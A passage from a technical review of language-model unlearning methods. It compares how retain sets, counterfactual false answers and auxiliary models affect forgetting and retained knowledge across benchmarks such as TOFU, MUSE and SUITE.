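As the ordinary retain questions were removed, forget quality fell from 0.52 to 0.22, with intermediate scores of 0.39, 0.45 and 0.34. Much of this drop may be noise, because the scores did not fall steadily and, with 400 questions, the whole drop corresponds to a change of only about seven questions in the largest gap between the curves. Ji and colleagues conclude that ULD doesn't need the ordinary retain set, but their results support this better for utility than for forgetting.

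#### No false answers for Harry Potter

In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-instruct on 400 passages from the Harry Potter books, each 512 tokens long, and then unlearned them. GPT-3.5 wrote two paraphrases of each passage, bringing the forget set to 1,200 examples. The retain set was 400 paragraphs of ordinary web text, with no false versions of the story.

| Model | ROUGE-L on book passages | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Accuracy on six benchmarks |
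|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the passages | 8.97 | 9.80 | 67.24 |
| After learning the passages | 16.98 | 9.81 | 66.93 |
| ULD | 4.58 | 9.95 | 66.85 |
| NPO with ordinary retain training | 5.76 | 14.85 | 61.77 |

ULD kept nearly all of the model's other abilities without any counterfactual data. On TOFU, the forgotten and retained questions look alike, so an assistant model that learns the form of one will interfere with the other. By contrast, a passage from a novel looks very different from a Wikipedia article or a multiple-choice science question. False answers may therefore be worth adding only when the model must keep answering questions similar to the forgotten ones.

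Ji and colleagues take ULD's low ROUGE-L score, 4.58, as a sign of effective unlearning. But the same model scored twice that before it learned the passages, so ULD overshot if the goal is to match a model that never had this fine-tuning. ULD also didn't remove the story. Given a passage that mentions Potter and Dumbledore, the unlearned model continued with Severus and Lord Voldemort, in clumsy sentences that differed from the book's.

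### The same examples in an ordinary model

In ULD, the assistant should assign equal probability to every next token in a false answer. The same example has a different effect in an ordinary unlearning method, which has no assistant.

Ordinary retain training on these examples trains the model to assert the false name. If each question has two false answers, the optimal model gives each half the probability. Some unlearning methods train models to give false answers on purpose, but the retain set is supposed to contain knowledge the model should keep, and these answers are false.

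A KL retain term has the opposite problem because it preserves the model's old predictions. After the Kuwait City question and the stock phrasing, the old prediction is "Basil", so the retain term preserves the name that the forget term is meant to remove.

Training the main model towards a flat distribution on the forget answers doesn't work either. Ji and colleagues tried this in response to a reviewer. Even with ordinary retain training, forget quality was 3 × 10⁻²¹, lower than for the model with nothing unlearned, and forget ROUGE-L was 2.9. A flat distribution destroys an answer's grammar as well as its facts, while the reference model's answers are still grammatical. A flat distribution is harmless in the assistant model because it leaves the main model's output unchanged.

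Predictably, the baselines got worse when Ji and colleagues gave them the same paraphrases and false answers on the 10 per cent split. The paper's main text and appendix report conflicting results for these runs. The table shows model utility. "Offset" is an earlier method that also corrects the main model with an assistant, but trains the assistant with the conventional unlearning losses.

| Method | Original data | Added data, main text | Added data, appendix |
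|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 0.05 | 0 | 0.09 |
| DPO with KL term | 0.03 | 0 | 0.05 |
| NPO with KL term | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Offset, NPO with KL term | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

The often-cited fall for NPO with a KL term is from 0.32 to 0.08, but the appendix gives the final value as 0.21. In both versions, the methods that had any utility to begin with lost much of it, and forget quality fell too. In the appendix, NPO with ordinary retain training dropped from 0.53 to 0.30 in utility and from 0.29 to 0.05 in forget quality. ULD's own ablation can't be confirmed from the appendix, because three of the four ULD rows there are exact copies of Offset rows, evidently by mistake.

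One pair of runs shows the effect of the paraphrases alone, because plain NPO has no retain term and so the false answers can't affect it. Adding the paraphrases lowered its utility from 0.26 to 0.18 and its forget quality from 0.09 to 0.003. This conflicts with the comparison by Xu, Du and colleagues, in which enlarging the forget set slightly raised NPO's forget quality on the same split. Xu, Du and colleagues used a newer Llama model and often only one rephrasing per statement, while Ji and colleagues used two.

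#### More examples or more updates?

The larger set also gives the baselines about three times as many updates, and extra updates damage a model under gradient ascent. This could explain much of the lost utility. It is a weaker explanation for the lost forget quality, at least if Ji and colleagues also picked the epoch with the best forget quality here, as they did in their main comparison. They could then have picked an early epoch, when the model was less damaged.

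Sun and Li (2025) ran a control for this, though for another kind of augmentation, in *iShumei-Chinchunmei at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, which describes their entry in an unlearning competition. Unlearning had worked on short answers but sometimes failed on long ones, so they cut long texts into sentences and moved the earlier sentences into the prompt, turning one long example into several short ones. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model for the same number of updates with and without the extra examples. The score averages performance on the unlearning tasks, resistance to a test for traces of the training data, and general knowledge.

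| Updates | With added examples | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 484 | 0.217 | 0.137 |
| 646 | 0.254 | 0.209 |
| 807 | 0.421 | 0.255 |

More updates helped, and the added examples helped beyond that. Sun and Li used a forget loss of $1/\mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual prediction loss. This loss flattens out as the model forgets, so long training is less risky than with gradient ascent. The general-knowledge part of the score was between 0.27 and 0.29 in all six runs, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing, so we can't learn much from the experiment about damage to other knowledge. It does show that the control missing for ULD and its baselines would have been easy to run.

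More generally, whether added data helps seems to depend on the method. *Data Augmentation Improves Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports substantial gains in image classifiers for methods prone to overfitting, and smaller ones for SalUn, which uses a map of important parameters to guide its updates. Ji similarly describes the augmentation as "mostly useful for our method" in the slides for the conference talk.

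ULD's settings may have contributed to that. Its retain weight was 6.5, which looks tuned, while the baselines used 1. If Ji and colleagues tuned it with both additions in place, the runs without those additions were at a disadvantage unrelated to the data. *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* (2026), which treats ULD as one case of a broader family, criticizes the use of rules of thumb or grid search to choose settings for such methods, and proposes a procedure for setting the strength of the correction.

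### Later methods use a second model instead

No one appears to have repeated ULD's data ablation. Later work on subtracting logits mostly avoids the need for false answers by adding another model. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025), in *UCD*, fine-tune one small model on the forget set and another on the retain set, and subtract the difference:

$$\log p_{\text{new}}=\log p-\alpha\,\bigl(\log p_{\text{forget}}-\log p_{\text{retain}}\bigr).$$

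Both small models learn how TOFU answers begin, so the stock phrasing largely cancels out, and only the first model gives extra probability to "Basil". If the gap between the small models is proportional to the gap between the main model and its retrained version, some value of $\alpha$ recovers the retrained model exactly. ULD uses the same formula with a flat distribution in place of the retain model. Its single assistant must therefore contain the forgotten facts and as little ordinary language as possible, which is the purpose of the false answers and flat targets. This may be why the added data matters so much more for ULD than for other methods.

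Suriyakumar and colleagues tested their method on TOFU's 5 per cent split, with Llama-2-13B as the main model and 7B versions as the small ones. Averaging over three random seeds, they could not distinguish the result from the reference model by the usual test. They also unlearned BBC news articles from MUSE, another benchmark, where their method scored 43.9 on retained knowledge, against 46.2 for the reference model and 34.3 for NPO with a retain term. These results use the best of four values of $\alpha$. They did not compare their method with ULD, so it's unclear whether a second model works better than false answers.

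*Divergence Decoding* (2026) also relies on auxiliary models. On TOFU, it uses the benchmark's two existing 1-billion-parameter models, one trained with the forget data and one without. Outside a benchmark, a model that has never seen the forget data can be hard to find. Suriyakumar and colleagues left out MUSE's Harry Potter task because they would have had to pretrain a Llama-2 from scratch to get one. ULD needs only the forget set, a language model to write the variants, and the first few layers of the model it is correcting.

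## Which same-form questions with true answers belong in the retain set?

Counterfactual data can teach a model false claims. Same-form questions in the retain set avoid this because their answers are true.

### Damage by topic and damage by form

Hwan Chang and Hwanhee Lee measured this damage in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* (2025). Earlier work had assumed that unlearning mostly harms knowledge close to the target in subject, so it checked "neighbour sets" of related people. Chang and Lee compared three kinds of neighbour. For a model that has to forget J. K. Rowling and Stephen King, they would be:

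- Domain neighbours, who share the target's profession. One question asks on which river Mark Twain worked as a steamboat pilot.
- Entity neighbours, who have close ties to the target, such as Emma Watson, who starred in the Harry Potter films. The two people's Wikipedia pages must link to each other.
- Syntactic neighbours, which are same-form questions about anyone else. "When was Nelson Mandela born?" has the form of "When was Stephen King born?".

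To build the third set, Chang and Lee used GPT-4o to replace the names, dates and organisations in the forget questions with placeholders, then compared the results by normalised edit distance. The two birth-date questions score about 0.62 with the names in place and 1 with placeholders. When at least three forget questions shared a pattern, they filled it with new names and kept only the questions the model could already answer.

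They unlearned ten famous people from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B-chat, using gradient ascent, NPO, DPO and training on "I don't know" answers. For each neighbour set they reported the relative change

$$\text{RUD}=\frac{M_{\text{after}}-M_{\text{before}}}{M_{\text{before}}}\times 100,$$

where $M$ averages ROUGE, embedding similarity, answer probability and a score for factual agreement. They tuned every method to a similar level of forgetting, so that none could look gentle just because it had removed little.

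Performance dropped most on same-form questions, both for the real people and for TOFU. For the real people, it dropped about equally on domain and entity neighbours. TOFU has no entity neighbours because its authors are invented. Performance dropped more on questions that shared both the form and the subject of the forget set than on questions that shared only one.

Two birth-date questions share a sentence pattern, but they also ask for the same kind of fact, so the damage might follow the relation between a person and a date instead of the wording. Chang and Lee had GPT-4o reword each retained question in three ways, and the same-form group still lost more than a group with different forms. If the damage depended only on wording, rewording a question about Mandela should have prevented it. They conclude that the model also reacts to the underlying meaning. Separating the two effects would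 require asking for birth dates in unfamiliar wordings and using the familiar wording to ask for something else.

Their other two checks are weaker. In one, they compared same-form questions about people, companies, creative works, fictional characters and products. The forget set was about people, yet under most methods the questions about people lost less than the other categories, which suggests that closeness in subject wasn't the main factor. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that shared subject and shared form together do the worst damage. The model may also have known the answers in some categories less firmly, and a small loss on a weakly known fact can be a large percentage on a relative score.

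The other check tracked gradient sizes during gradient ascent on a same-form set. The gradients grew faster on similar questions than on dissimilar ones. But examples with a higher loss tend to have larger gradients, so this partly measures the same damage again. Whether an update on one question harms another depends on the directions of the two gradients as well as their sizes.

### Training on each kind of neighbour

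In *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023), Yao, Xu and Liu unlearned harmful replies from a small model, OPT-1.3B, and found that the format of the normal data had a large effect on normal performance. They recommended using the same format as the forget data, where format meant a broad category such as question-answer pairs, book text, chat or multiple choice. Chang and Lee's later results suggest that matching at this level isn't enough, because the steamboat question is also a question with a short answer.

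Chang and Lee then used each neighbour set in turn as the retain set and tested on all three. They did this with ordinary retain training and with a KL term, and averaged the results over the four unlearning methods. Training on same-form questions protected same-form questions better than training on the other sets did, by 14.7 percentage points with ordinary training and 7.35 with the KL term.

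Unsurprisingly, a retain set protects its own kind of question best. But same-form questions often did as well as questions about related people, or better, even on tests about related people, and this matters more for choosing a retain set. One reason may be that unlearning does less damage to answers about related people to begin with, so questions about them have less to protect.

### How SUITE divides up the retain set

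Peleg, Singh and colleagues test a finer division with SUITE, the dataset in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. It has four forget topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Gemini-3-Pro wrote 25 single facts per topic, and the team checked them with ChatGPT and by hand. Their prompt told Gemini to leave out facts that anyone could guess, such as which of two boosters failed.

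Each fact has three kinds of question. A direct question names the topic and asks for the fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. A reverse question gives the answer, 73 seconds, and asks which shuttle broke apart that long after liftoff. An indirect question asks for the number but calls the event "the disaster of January 1986" instead of naming the shuttle. Training uses direct and reverse questions, each in 15 reworded or fill-in-the-blank variants. Indirect questions are used only in the test.

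The retain side for the Challenger topic has these parts. The test counts in the last three rows are inferred from the published averages and reproduce them exactly.

| Kind | Example | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject (tier 0) | The year of the shuttle Challenger's first flight | 25 | 25 |
| Related topics (tiers 1–10) | The Columbia disaster, Chernobyl, the Hindenburg | 250 | 250 |
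| More distant topics (tiers 11–15) | Apollo 11, Three Mile Island | 0 | 125 |
| Same form | How many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres | 75 | 100 |
| Same word | The depth of Challenger Deep, an ocean trench | 50 | 50 |
| General knowledge | The year of Julius Caesar's assassination | 50 | 100 |

The Bolt question separates form from relation better than a second birth-date question would, because it keeps the opening words and the unit of the answer but asks about a different kind of event.

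Peleg and colleagues built LKF\*, modelled on Singh and colleagues' earlier dataset, to find out what a simpler set misses. Its forget set contains only direct questions, and its retain set contains only tiers 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered correctly after unlearning with LKF\*, for four kinds of question that LKF\* leaves out. PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem.

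| Method | Same subject | Same form | Same word | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 44 | 36 | 70 | 86 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 6 | 42 | 64 |
| NPO | 16 | 26 | 58 | 85 |
| PDU | 12 | 20 | 64 | 87 |
| RMU | 0 | 34 | 56 | 84 |
| JensUn | 0 | 24 | 64 | 88 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 36 | 70 | 87 |

The same-form column supports Chang and Lee. Under GradDiff, NPO, PDU and JensUn, these questions lost a far larger share of their correct answers than general knowledge did. But questions about the shuttle lost the most under every method, which goes against the idea that form matters more than subject. The original model knew the answers to 11 of the 25 questions, so a score of zero means that all 11 were lost.

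The two studies mean different things by "close neighbour". Chang and Lee, like *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025), study entity-level unlearning, so their closest neighbours are other people. On TOFU, that makes the Taipei question about the closest neighbour the retain set can include. When a request covers only part of what the model knows about a subject, the remaining facts about that subject are most at risk of being forgotten too, so including them in the retain set is at least as important as including same-form questions.

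### From LKF\* to SUITE

Peleg and colleagues then trained the same methods on SUITE. The next table shows the percentage of Challenger facts the model still revealed (lower is better) and the average score on the 650 retain questions. In the "worst case" figures, a fact counts as revealed if any question of any kind led the model to reveal it. Each fact is worth four percentage points.

| Method | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Worst case | Retain score |
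|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92 | 100 | 100 | 51.1 |
| GradDiff | 12 → 4 | 8 → 0 | 16 → 4 | 23.8 → 45.2 |
| NPO | 28 → 12 | 92 → 0 | 96 → 12 | 40.8 → 39.8 |
| PDU | 24 → 20 | 92 → 24 | 92 → 36 | 39.5 → 46.8 |
| RMU | 80 → 68 | 100 → 96 | 100 → 100 | 46.9 → 49.8 |
| JensUn | 0 → 0 | 12 → 0 | 12 → 0 | 45.7 → 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 0 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 47.1 → 50.5 |

Five of the six methods forgot more, and all but NPO also kept more. Peleg and colleagues conclude that the choice of data matters at least as much as the choice of method. That may be right, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of same-form questions, because SUITE also adds reverse questions, facts about the shuttle, more distant topics, lexical questions and general knowledge.

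Most of the improvement in forgetting seems to come from the reverse questions, which are on the forget side. NPO's worst-case score fell by 84 points, but by only 16 on direct and indirect questions. After LKF\*, the NPO model still answered 92 per cent of the reverse questions, a type it had never trained on.

RMU failed even with reverse questions in training. After LKF\*, the model had produced gibberish for every question containing "Challenger" with a capital C but answered normally when the word was in lower case. It had apparently learned to react to one token. Reverse and indirect questions don't contain that token, which would explain why the model still reveals the facts when asked them.

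The settings changed along with the data. GradDiff's learning rate, the size of its training steps, was ten times higher on LKF\* than on SUITE. LKF\* tests retention on reworded versions of its own training questions, where GradDiff scored 44.9, compared with 23.8 on new questions. The poor test set therefore made a destructive learning rate look safe. Some of GradDiff's 21-point gain in retention probably comes from the lower learning rate on SUITE.

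#### Removing only the same-form questions

One ablation isolates the same-form questions. Peleg and colleagues trained JensUn++ without one part of the retain set at a time, adjusting the number of epochs so that every run processed the same number of examples.

| Removed from training | Retain score | Correct on same-form test (of 100) | Correct on tiers 1–10 (of 250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.5 | 32 | 86 |
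| Same-form questions | 48.5 | 30 | 77 |
| General knowledge | 50.0 | 33 | 82 |
| Lexical questions | 49.5 | 31 | 81 |

None of the forget facts appeared in any run. Removing the same-form questions lowered the score the most, but the two-point drop is only 13 questions out of 650. Only two of those 13 were same-form, and nine came from the related topics in tiers 1 to 10.

The same-form questions did little here to protect performance on other questions of the same form. One possible reason is that the other retain questions are rewritten in the forget set's formats during training, so the model is still trained to answer in those formats. There was also little damage to prevent, since JensUn++ left the same-form score at 36 after LKF\*, which had no same-form questions. The same ablation with GradDiff would be a better test, because its same-form score fell from 36 to 6 on LKF\*.

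### Pairing each retain question with a forget question

In SUITE, Peleg and colleagues also pair every same-form question with the specific rewording of the forget question that it came from. They write the other retain questions in the same format as the forget questions they are paired with, such as fill-in-the-blank. The forget and retain sets are the same size, up to 450 examples each. To match the sizes, they include each direct forget question 15 times and each reverse question three times.

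A simple model suggests why this might help. Suppose the gradient of a forget example is $s_k+c_f$ and that of a retain example is $s_m+c_r$, where $s$ comes from the format and $c$ from the content. With equal weights and a step size $\eta$, one GradDiff update is

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,\bigl[(s_k-s_m)+(c_f-c_r)\bigr].$$

When the two examples have the same format, $s_k=s_m$, so the format terms cancel, leaving only the content terms. Without pairing, the format terms cancel only on average over a full pass through the data, and a single update can still push against a format. On this account, which assumes a cleaner split between format and content than real gradients will have, pairing makes training less noisy but doesn't change its overall direction.

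The measured effect on forgetting was large. These figures are again for the Challenger topic and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

| Method | Facts revealed, paired | Facts revealed, unpaired | Retain score, paired | Retain score, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 4 | 40 | 45.2 | 46.2 |
| NPO | 12 | 28 | 39.8 | 42.9 |
| PDU | 36 | 72 | 46.8 | 48.0 |
| JensUn | 0 | 12 | 49.1 | 46.9 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 50.5 | 48.0 |

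Peleg and colleagues introduce pairing to improve retention, but it did so only for JensUn and JensUn++. With GradDiff, NPO and PDU, pairing increased forgetting and reduced retention.

Stronger training has the same effect. In the search for good settings, a GradDiff run with a 40 per cent lower learning rate and a smaller retain weight revealed 40 per cent of the facts and scored 45.8 on retention, almost the same as the unpaired run. So for GradDiff, removing the pairing had about the same effect as weakening the training. A fair comparison would tune the paired and unpaired versions separately. The gains for JensUn and JensUn++ are harder to dismiss because forgetting and retention both improved or held steady. Even so, raising JensUn++'s learning rate by a third lowered retention by 2.3 points, about as much as removing the pairing did.

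### True answers the model doesn't know

Llama could answer only 36 of the 100 same-form test questions before unlearning. If the training questions are similar, it could not have answered most of them either, so ordinary retain training teaches it new facts as well as preserving old ones.

When all four topics were unlearned together, Llama memorised the retain set without protecting other knowledge any better. Its accuracy on the retain training questions rose from 43.6 per cent to 93.8 per cent with NPO and 94.9 per cent with PDU. On questions outside the training set, its accuracy fell slightly, from 53.2 per cent to 50.6 per cent with NPO and 52.4 per cent with PDU.

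Chang and Lee avoid this by keeping only the questions that the model already answers correctly. JensUn++ avoids it with a retain loss that gives the model the true answer as context but trains it to reproduce the original model's predictions at each token, with half the weight on the first token. After JensUn++, Llama scored 47.3 per cent on the retain training questions, close to its original score. On LKF\*, too, the methods that trained on the retain answers damaged retained knowledge more than those that matched the original model.

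For the forget questions, JensUn++ trains the model to refuse. Peleg and colleagues first asked each model about things that don't exist, such as the currency of "Thalvoria", and copied its way of declining. They then put "Unfortunately," in front. In half of the draws, the refusal starts right after the question. In the other half, the training text first gives one or more tokens $i$ of the true answer $y$, with probability

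$$\pi(i)=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1/i}{\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}1/k}, \qquad i\ge 1,$$

and the model has to switch to the refusal from there. This deals with the weakness that Yoon and colleagues found in other methods, where the start of an answer was enough to draw out the name. Without it, the model revealed 48 per cent of the Challenger facts instead of none, even though the training loss had fallen below one in a million.

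JensUn++ also rescales the forget loss at each step by the ratio of the retain gradient's size to the forget gradient's. After Llama unlearned the four topics one after another with JensUn++, its answers revealed 3 per cent of the facts and contained no gibberish. With the older JensUn, its answers revealed 14 per cent, and 77 per cent of those to forget questions were gibberish.

Including same-form questions in the retain set doesn't preserve performance on them with every method. After the same sequence, JensUn++ scored 38.5 on these questions, matching the original Llama, but NPO dropped to 24.8. On Qwen3.5-9B, NPO fell from 33.5 to 11.8. When the four topics were unlearned together, NPO scored much higher, 37.5 on Llama and 30.2 on Qwen. Perhaps training on each new topic damages the knowledge that earlier retain sets protected.

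### Relearning on the retain set

Peleg and colleagues also fine-tuned the unlearned models on the retain training set. This comes close to the stronger attack that Yoon and colleagues did not run, because the same-form questions in the retain training set come from rewordings of the forget set. The table shows the percentage of facts revealed in the worst case, before and after this relearning, for models that had unlearned all four topics together.

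| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Ministral-3-3B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 38 → 62 | 36 → 53 | 53 → 57 |
| NPO | 35 → 51 | 62 → 54 | 43 → 39 |
| PDU | 62 → 66 | 64 → 71 | 38 → 62 |
| JensUn | 8 → 18 | 20 → 45 | 4 → 20 |
| JensUn++ | 8 → 11 | 0 → 23 | 10 → 12 |

If unlearning fails by suppressing stock phrasing, then same-form questions in the retain set should keep that phrasing intact, and training on them again should have nothing to repair. GradDiff on Llama doesn't fit this well, since it regained 24 of 100 facts. But it answered only 57.6 per cent of the retain training questions before relearning and 97.1 per cent afterwards, so there may still have been phrasing to repair. That explanation doesn't work for NPO, which had already learned nearly the whole retain set and still regained 16 facts on Llama, although it lost a few on the other two models.

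The method made a large difference when the data was held fixed. In a separate test on the Challenger topic, relearning raised JensUn++ from 0 to 16 per cent. It reached 48 per cent when the refusal left out "Unfortunately," and 44 per cent when the losses were not rescaled. Anyone who adds same-form questions to a retain set should still test whether training on those questions brings the facts back.

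Hostile prompts had less effect. Peleg and colleagues rewrote each direct question in ten ways, including French and Spanish translations, scrambled word order, role-play, riddles and letters swapped for digits. These prompts, none of which appeared in training, raised the worst-case score by at most two points when the topics came one after another and by at most five when they came together. Peleg and colleagues take this as evidence that the boundary between forget and retain knowledge carries over to new kinds of query. But the prompts weren't especially good at extracting facts even from the original Llama, which gave 64 per cent of the facts in response to them and 71 per cent in response to ordinary direct questions. Reverse and indirect questions usually extracted more than the hostile prompts did.

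### How large does the retain set have to be?

SUITE's retain set is small compared with some others. *Opt-Out* (2024) presents a dataset for forgetting 20 real entities, with 15,651 forget examples and 90,954 retain examples about 144 neighbouring entities, or nearly six retain examples per forget example. It selects retain data by subject, which Chang and Lee found less protective. A set that large may still contain many same-form questions if the questions about neighbours follow the same patterns as those about targets.

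For general knowledge, the size of the retain set seems to matter little. *RA$^2$* (2026) varies the number of retain passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, but keeps the total number of presentations in training fixed, so with 25 passages the model sees each one 20 times as often as with 500.

| Retain passages | MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
|---|---|
| 500 | 56.6 |
| 250 | 52.9 |
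| 100 | 55.9 |
| 50 | 54.9 |
| 25 | 56.0 |

The lowest score came from 250 passages, so the differences look like noise. When the number of passages was cut from 500 to 25, one score for knowledge closer to the forget set rose from 41.8 to 51.8 and another fell from 56.3 to 48.4.

Wikipedia passages don't have the form of a forget question, so we can't use the experiment to determine how many same-form questions a retain set needs. Its result is consistent with the SUITE ablation, where removing all the general-knowledge questions lowered the general-knowledge score only from 88 to 86. In a retain set with room for a few hundred examples, most can probably be questions close to the forget set in subject or form.

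Collecting even those takes time, so *CURaTE* (2026), which is designed for deletion requests that arrive while a model is in use, does not use a retain set. It reports that methods that need one use 3,800 retain examples on TOFU and 6,594 across the four benchmarks it covers.

Methods that screen incoming questions may still need contrasting examples. *CURaTE* describes one such method, GUARD, which trains a classifier with forget examples as positives and retain examples as negatives. The Taipei question would probably be a better negative for that classifier than the one about Mark Twain's river. A classifier trained with only the Twain question as a negative could separate the two sets by whether a question asks for an author's full name, and would then block the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa too.

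## What changes when the false answer becomes the answer to learn?

ULD trains its assistant model on the false name Faisal Nasser Al-Rashidi, but the assistant model doesn't learn to output it. Other methods use the same kind of example to train the main model to give the false answer in place of the true one.

Let $q$ be the Kuwait City question, $t$ the stock phrasing of the answer and $n'$ the false name. At the $i$-th token of the name, the two losses are

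$$\text{overwriting: } -\log p_\theta(n'_i\mid q,t,n'_{<i}), \qquad \text{flattening: } -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v}\log p_a(v\mid q,t,n'_{<i}).$$

Overwriting makes the model output Faisal Nasser Al-Rashidi as the author's full name. Flattening makes the assistant model assign every token the same probability. After subtraction, the main model generates the usual sentence with some other name, and the training data doesn't determine which one.

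### UnStar

*UnStar* (Sinha, Mandal and Kankanhalli, 2024) overwrites facts with "anti-samples", each made up of a reworded question, a false answer and a reason to believe that answer.

One method for making Mistral-7B-Instruct forget that Harry Potter studied at Hogwarts starts by prompting the model for 20 rewordings of the question and 20 words similar to the right answer, such as "Arcane Academy". The method uses edit distance and sentence embeddings to remove rewordings that drift off the subject and false answers that are nearly true. One such answer denies that Benedetto Varchi was Italian because he "was from Italy". The model is then asked each remaining rewording. If it still answers Hogwarts, it is given a false answer, prompted for a convincing justification, and fine-tuned on the rewording, the false answer and the justification. If forgetting is still incomplete, the method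 generates trickier rewordings. Retain questions go through a similar loop with true answers.

In the model example, the justification is that Potter attended Ilvermorny because it was North America's premier wizarding school. But most justifications in the appendix, such as "Harry Potter educates himself at the Enchanted Academy," give no reason. Sinha and colleagues don't report a run without justifications, so it's unclear whether the reasoning contributes anything.

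After training, the model answered the reworded prompts with invented schools and still identified Hermione and Ron as Potter's friends. But when given a sentence about someone whose forehead scar burns as he walks towards the great hall, it answered "Hogwarts". Sinha and colleagues count this as retained knowledge, although it is very close to the link they were trying to remove.

UnStar was also tested on unlearning real people with Wikipedia pages, where it came first among nine methods for both forgetting and utility. It scored 100 on both, but every measure was scaled so that the best method gets 100. UnStar scored 83 on "hallucination avoidance", the rate of refusals, which is strange for a method that teaches false answers. Gradient ascent scored 100 on that measure but 0 on response quality, so the judge may have counted broken text as refusal.

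### Why the false answer isn't enough

Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested whether learning a false answer removes the true one. Their method, *AltPO*, raises the probability of a false answer $a'$ and lowers that of the true answer $a$ in a single loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{2}{b}\log\sigma(b\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\log\frac{p_\theta(a'\mid q)}{p_0(a'\mid q)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(a\mid q)}{p_0(a\mid q)}.$$

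Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $p_0$ is the model before unlearning and $b$ is a constant. This is the DPO loss with a plausible falsehood in place of "I don't know". It is used alongside ordinary training on the retain set.

The table shows their ablation on TOFU's 10 per cent split with Llama-2-7B-chat. Coherence is the share of replies to forget questions that GPT-4o mini judged sensible and consistent with the question.

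| Forget loss | Forget quality | Model utility | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers up, ordinary training | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| False answers up, preference loss | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| False answers up, gradient ascent on true ones | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

Before unlearning, forget quality was 2 × 10⁻²⁰ and the largest gap between the truth-ratio curves was about 0.34. Ordinary training on false answers only narrowed the gap to about 0.29, while AltPO reduced it to about 0.05.

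A likely reason is that ordinary training pushes each wrong token down in proportion to its current probability. Suppose training has raised "Faisal" to 98 per cent and cut the true name, "Basil", to 1 per cent, while some third name has 0.001 per cent. Further training now does little to lower Basil, which is still 1,000 times as likely as the third name. The truth ratio detects this gap because it compares the true answer with false ones that training may never have used. Someone who sampled a hundred replies might also see the true name.

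The loss also suggests why plausible alternatives do less damage than refusals. Its gradient is

$$-2\sigma(-b\Delta)\,\bigl[\nabla\log p_\theta(a'\mid q)-\nabla\log p_\theta(a\mid q)\bigr],$$

so both answers always have the same weight. If they share the phrasing $t$, its contribution cancels throughout training, not just at the start as with NPO, and only the names are left. A refusal shares no phrasing with the true answer. The loss then pushes down the whole sentence and pushes up "I don't know" after every question of that form, which makes it easy for the model to learn to refuse the form.

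The false answers don't always keep the true answer's phrasing. The true answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents starts "The parents of Hsiao Yun-Hwa", but some alternatives begin with her father, and the cancellation stops at the first word that differs.

### Which false answer?

One criterion, from work on image classifiers, is that the false answer should match what a model retrained without the forgotten data would give. In *Debiasing Machine Unlearning with Counterfactual Examples* (2024), Chen, Wang and colleagues retrained a classifier without its rabbit images and found that it called 37 per cent of rabbits hamsters, 26 per cent mice and 19 per cent squirrels. Teaching a model to call rabbits eagles would therefore move it away from the retrained model. Chen and colleagues instead alter each forgotten image just enough to put it in a similar class, then train the classifier to treat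 the original like the altered version.

Random wrong labels can also work, at least when judged only by accuracy. *CaMU* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) creates counterfactuals by adding noise to retained images and giving them random wrong labels, then trains the classifier to treat forgotten images like these. When it removed one class of handwritten digits, the classifier recognised none of that class's test images, compared with 77 per cent without the counterfactuals. *CaMU* also holds the classifier's internal representations of retained images in place. Without this constraint, accuracy on the remaining training images fell from 92.5 to 88.1 per cent in a separate test that removed a random tenth of a clothing dataset.

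For text, the equivalent of a hamster is an answer a model might guess without the forget data, such as a plausible name for someone born in Kuwait City. Unlike a classifier, which has to choose a label from a fixed list, a language model can decline to answer, and its wrong answer may be a false claim about a person.

To generate alternative answers, Mekala and colleagues show the model the question and its true answer and ask it for another version with different plausible facts. In one example, the model changed Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents from a civil engineer and an unemployed mother to a florist and a chef. Two of its five alternatives were identical, so sampling five times doesn't guarantee five different answers.

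Using several alternative answers per question still seems to matter. Forget quality was 0.06 with one alternative, 0.10 with two, 0.74 with five and 0.25 with ten. The drop at ten is unexplained, and p-values are noisy, but one alternative was clearly worse than five. With five, training ran for two epochs instead of ten to keep the amount of computation equal, so extra updates don't explain the gain.

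### CiPO

*CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) applies overwriting to reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Such a model can mention a fact it was meant to forget while reasoning and then refuse to state it in the answer, so *CiPO* replaces both the reasoning and the answer.

In the paper's printed example, the question is the name of a male author born in Taipei on 15 April 1992, and the benchmark's true answer is Wei-Jun Chen. The model first writes a false answer, Shun-Lin Kao. A second prompt presents this name as the true answer and asks for confident reasoning that leads to it. The resulting text states that Kao was born in Taipei, claims to confirm his birth date, and credits him with books on leadership.

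Training starts with a warm-up on these false examples. In each later epoch, the current model answers the forget questions again, and CiPO trains it to prefer the false response $y_c$ to its own latest response $y_s$:

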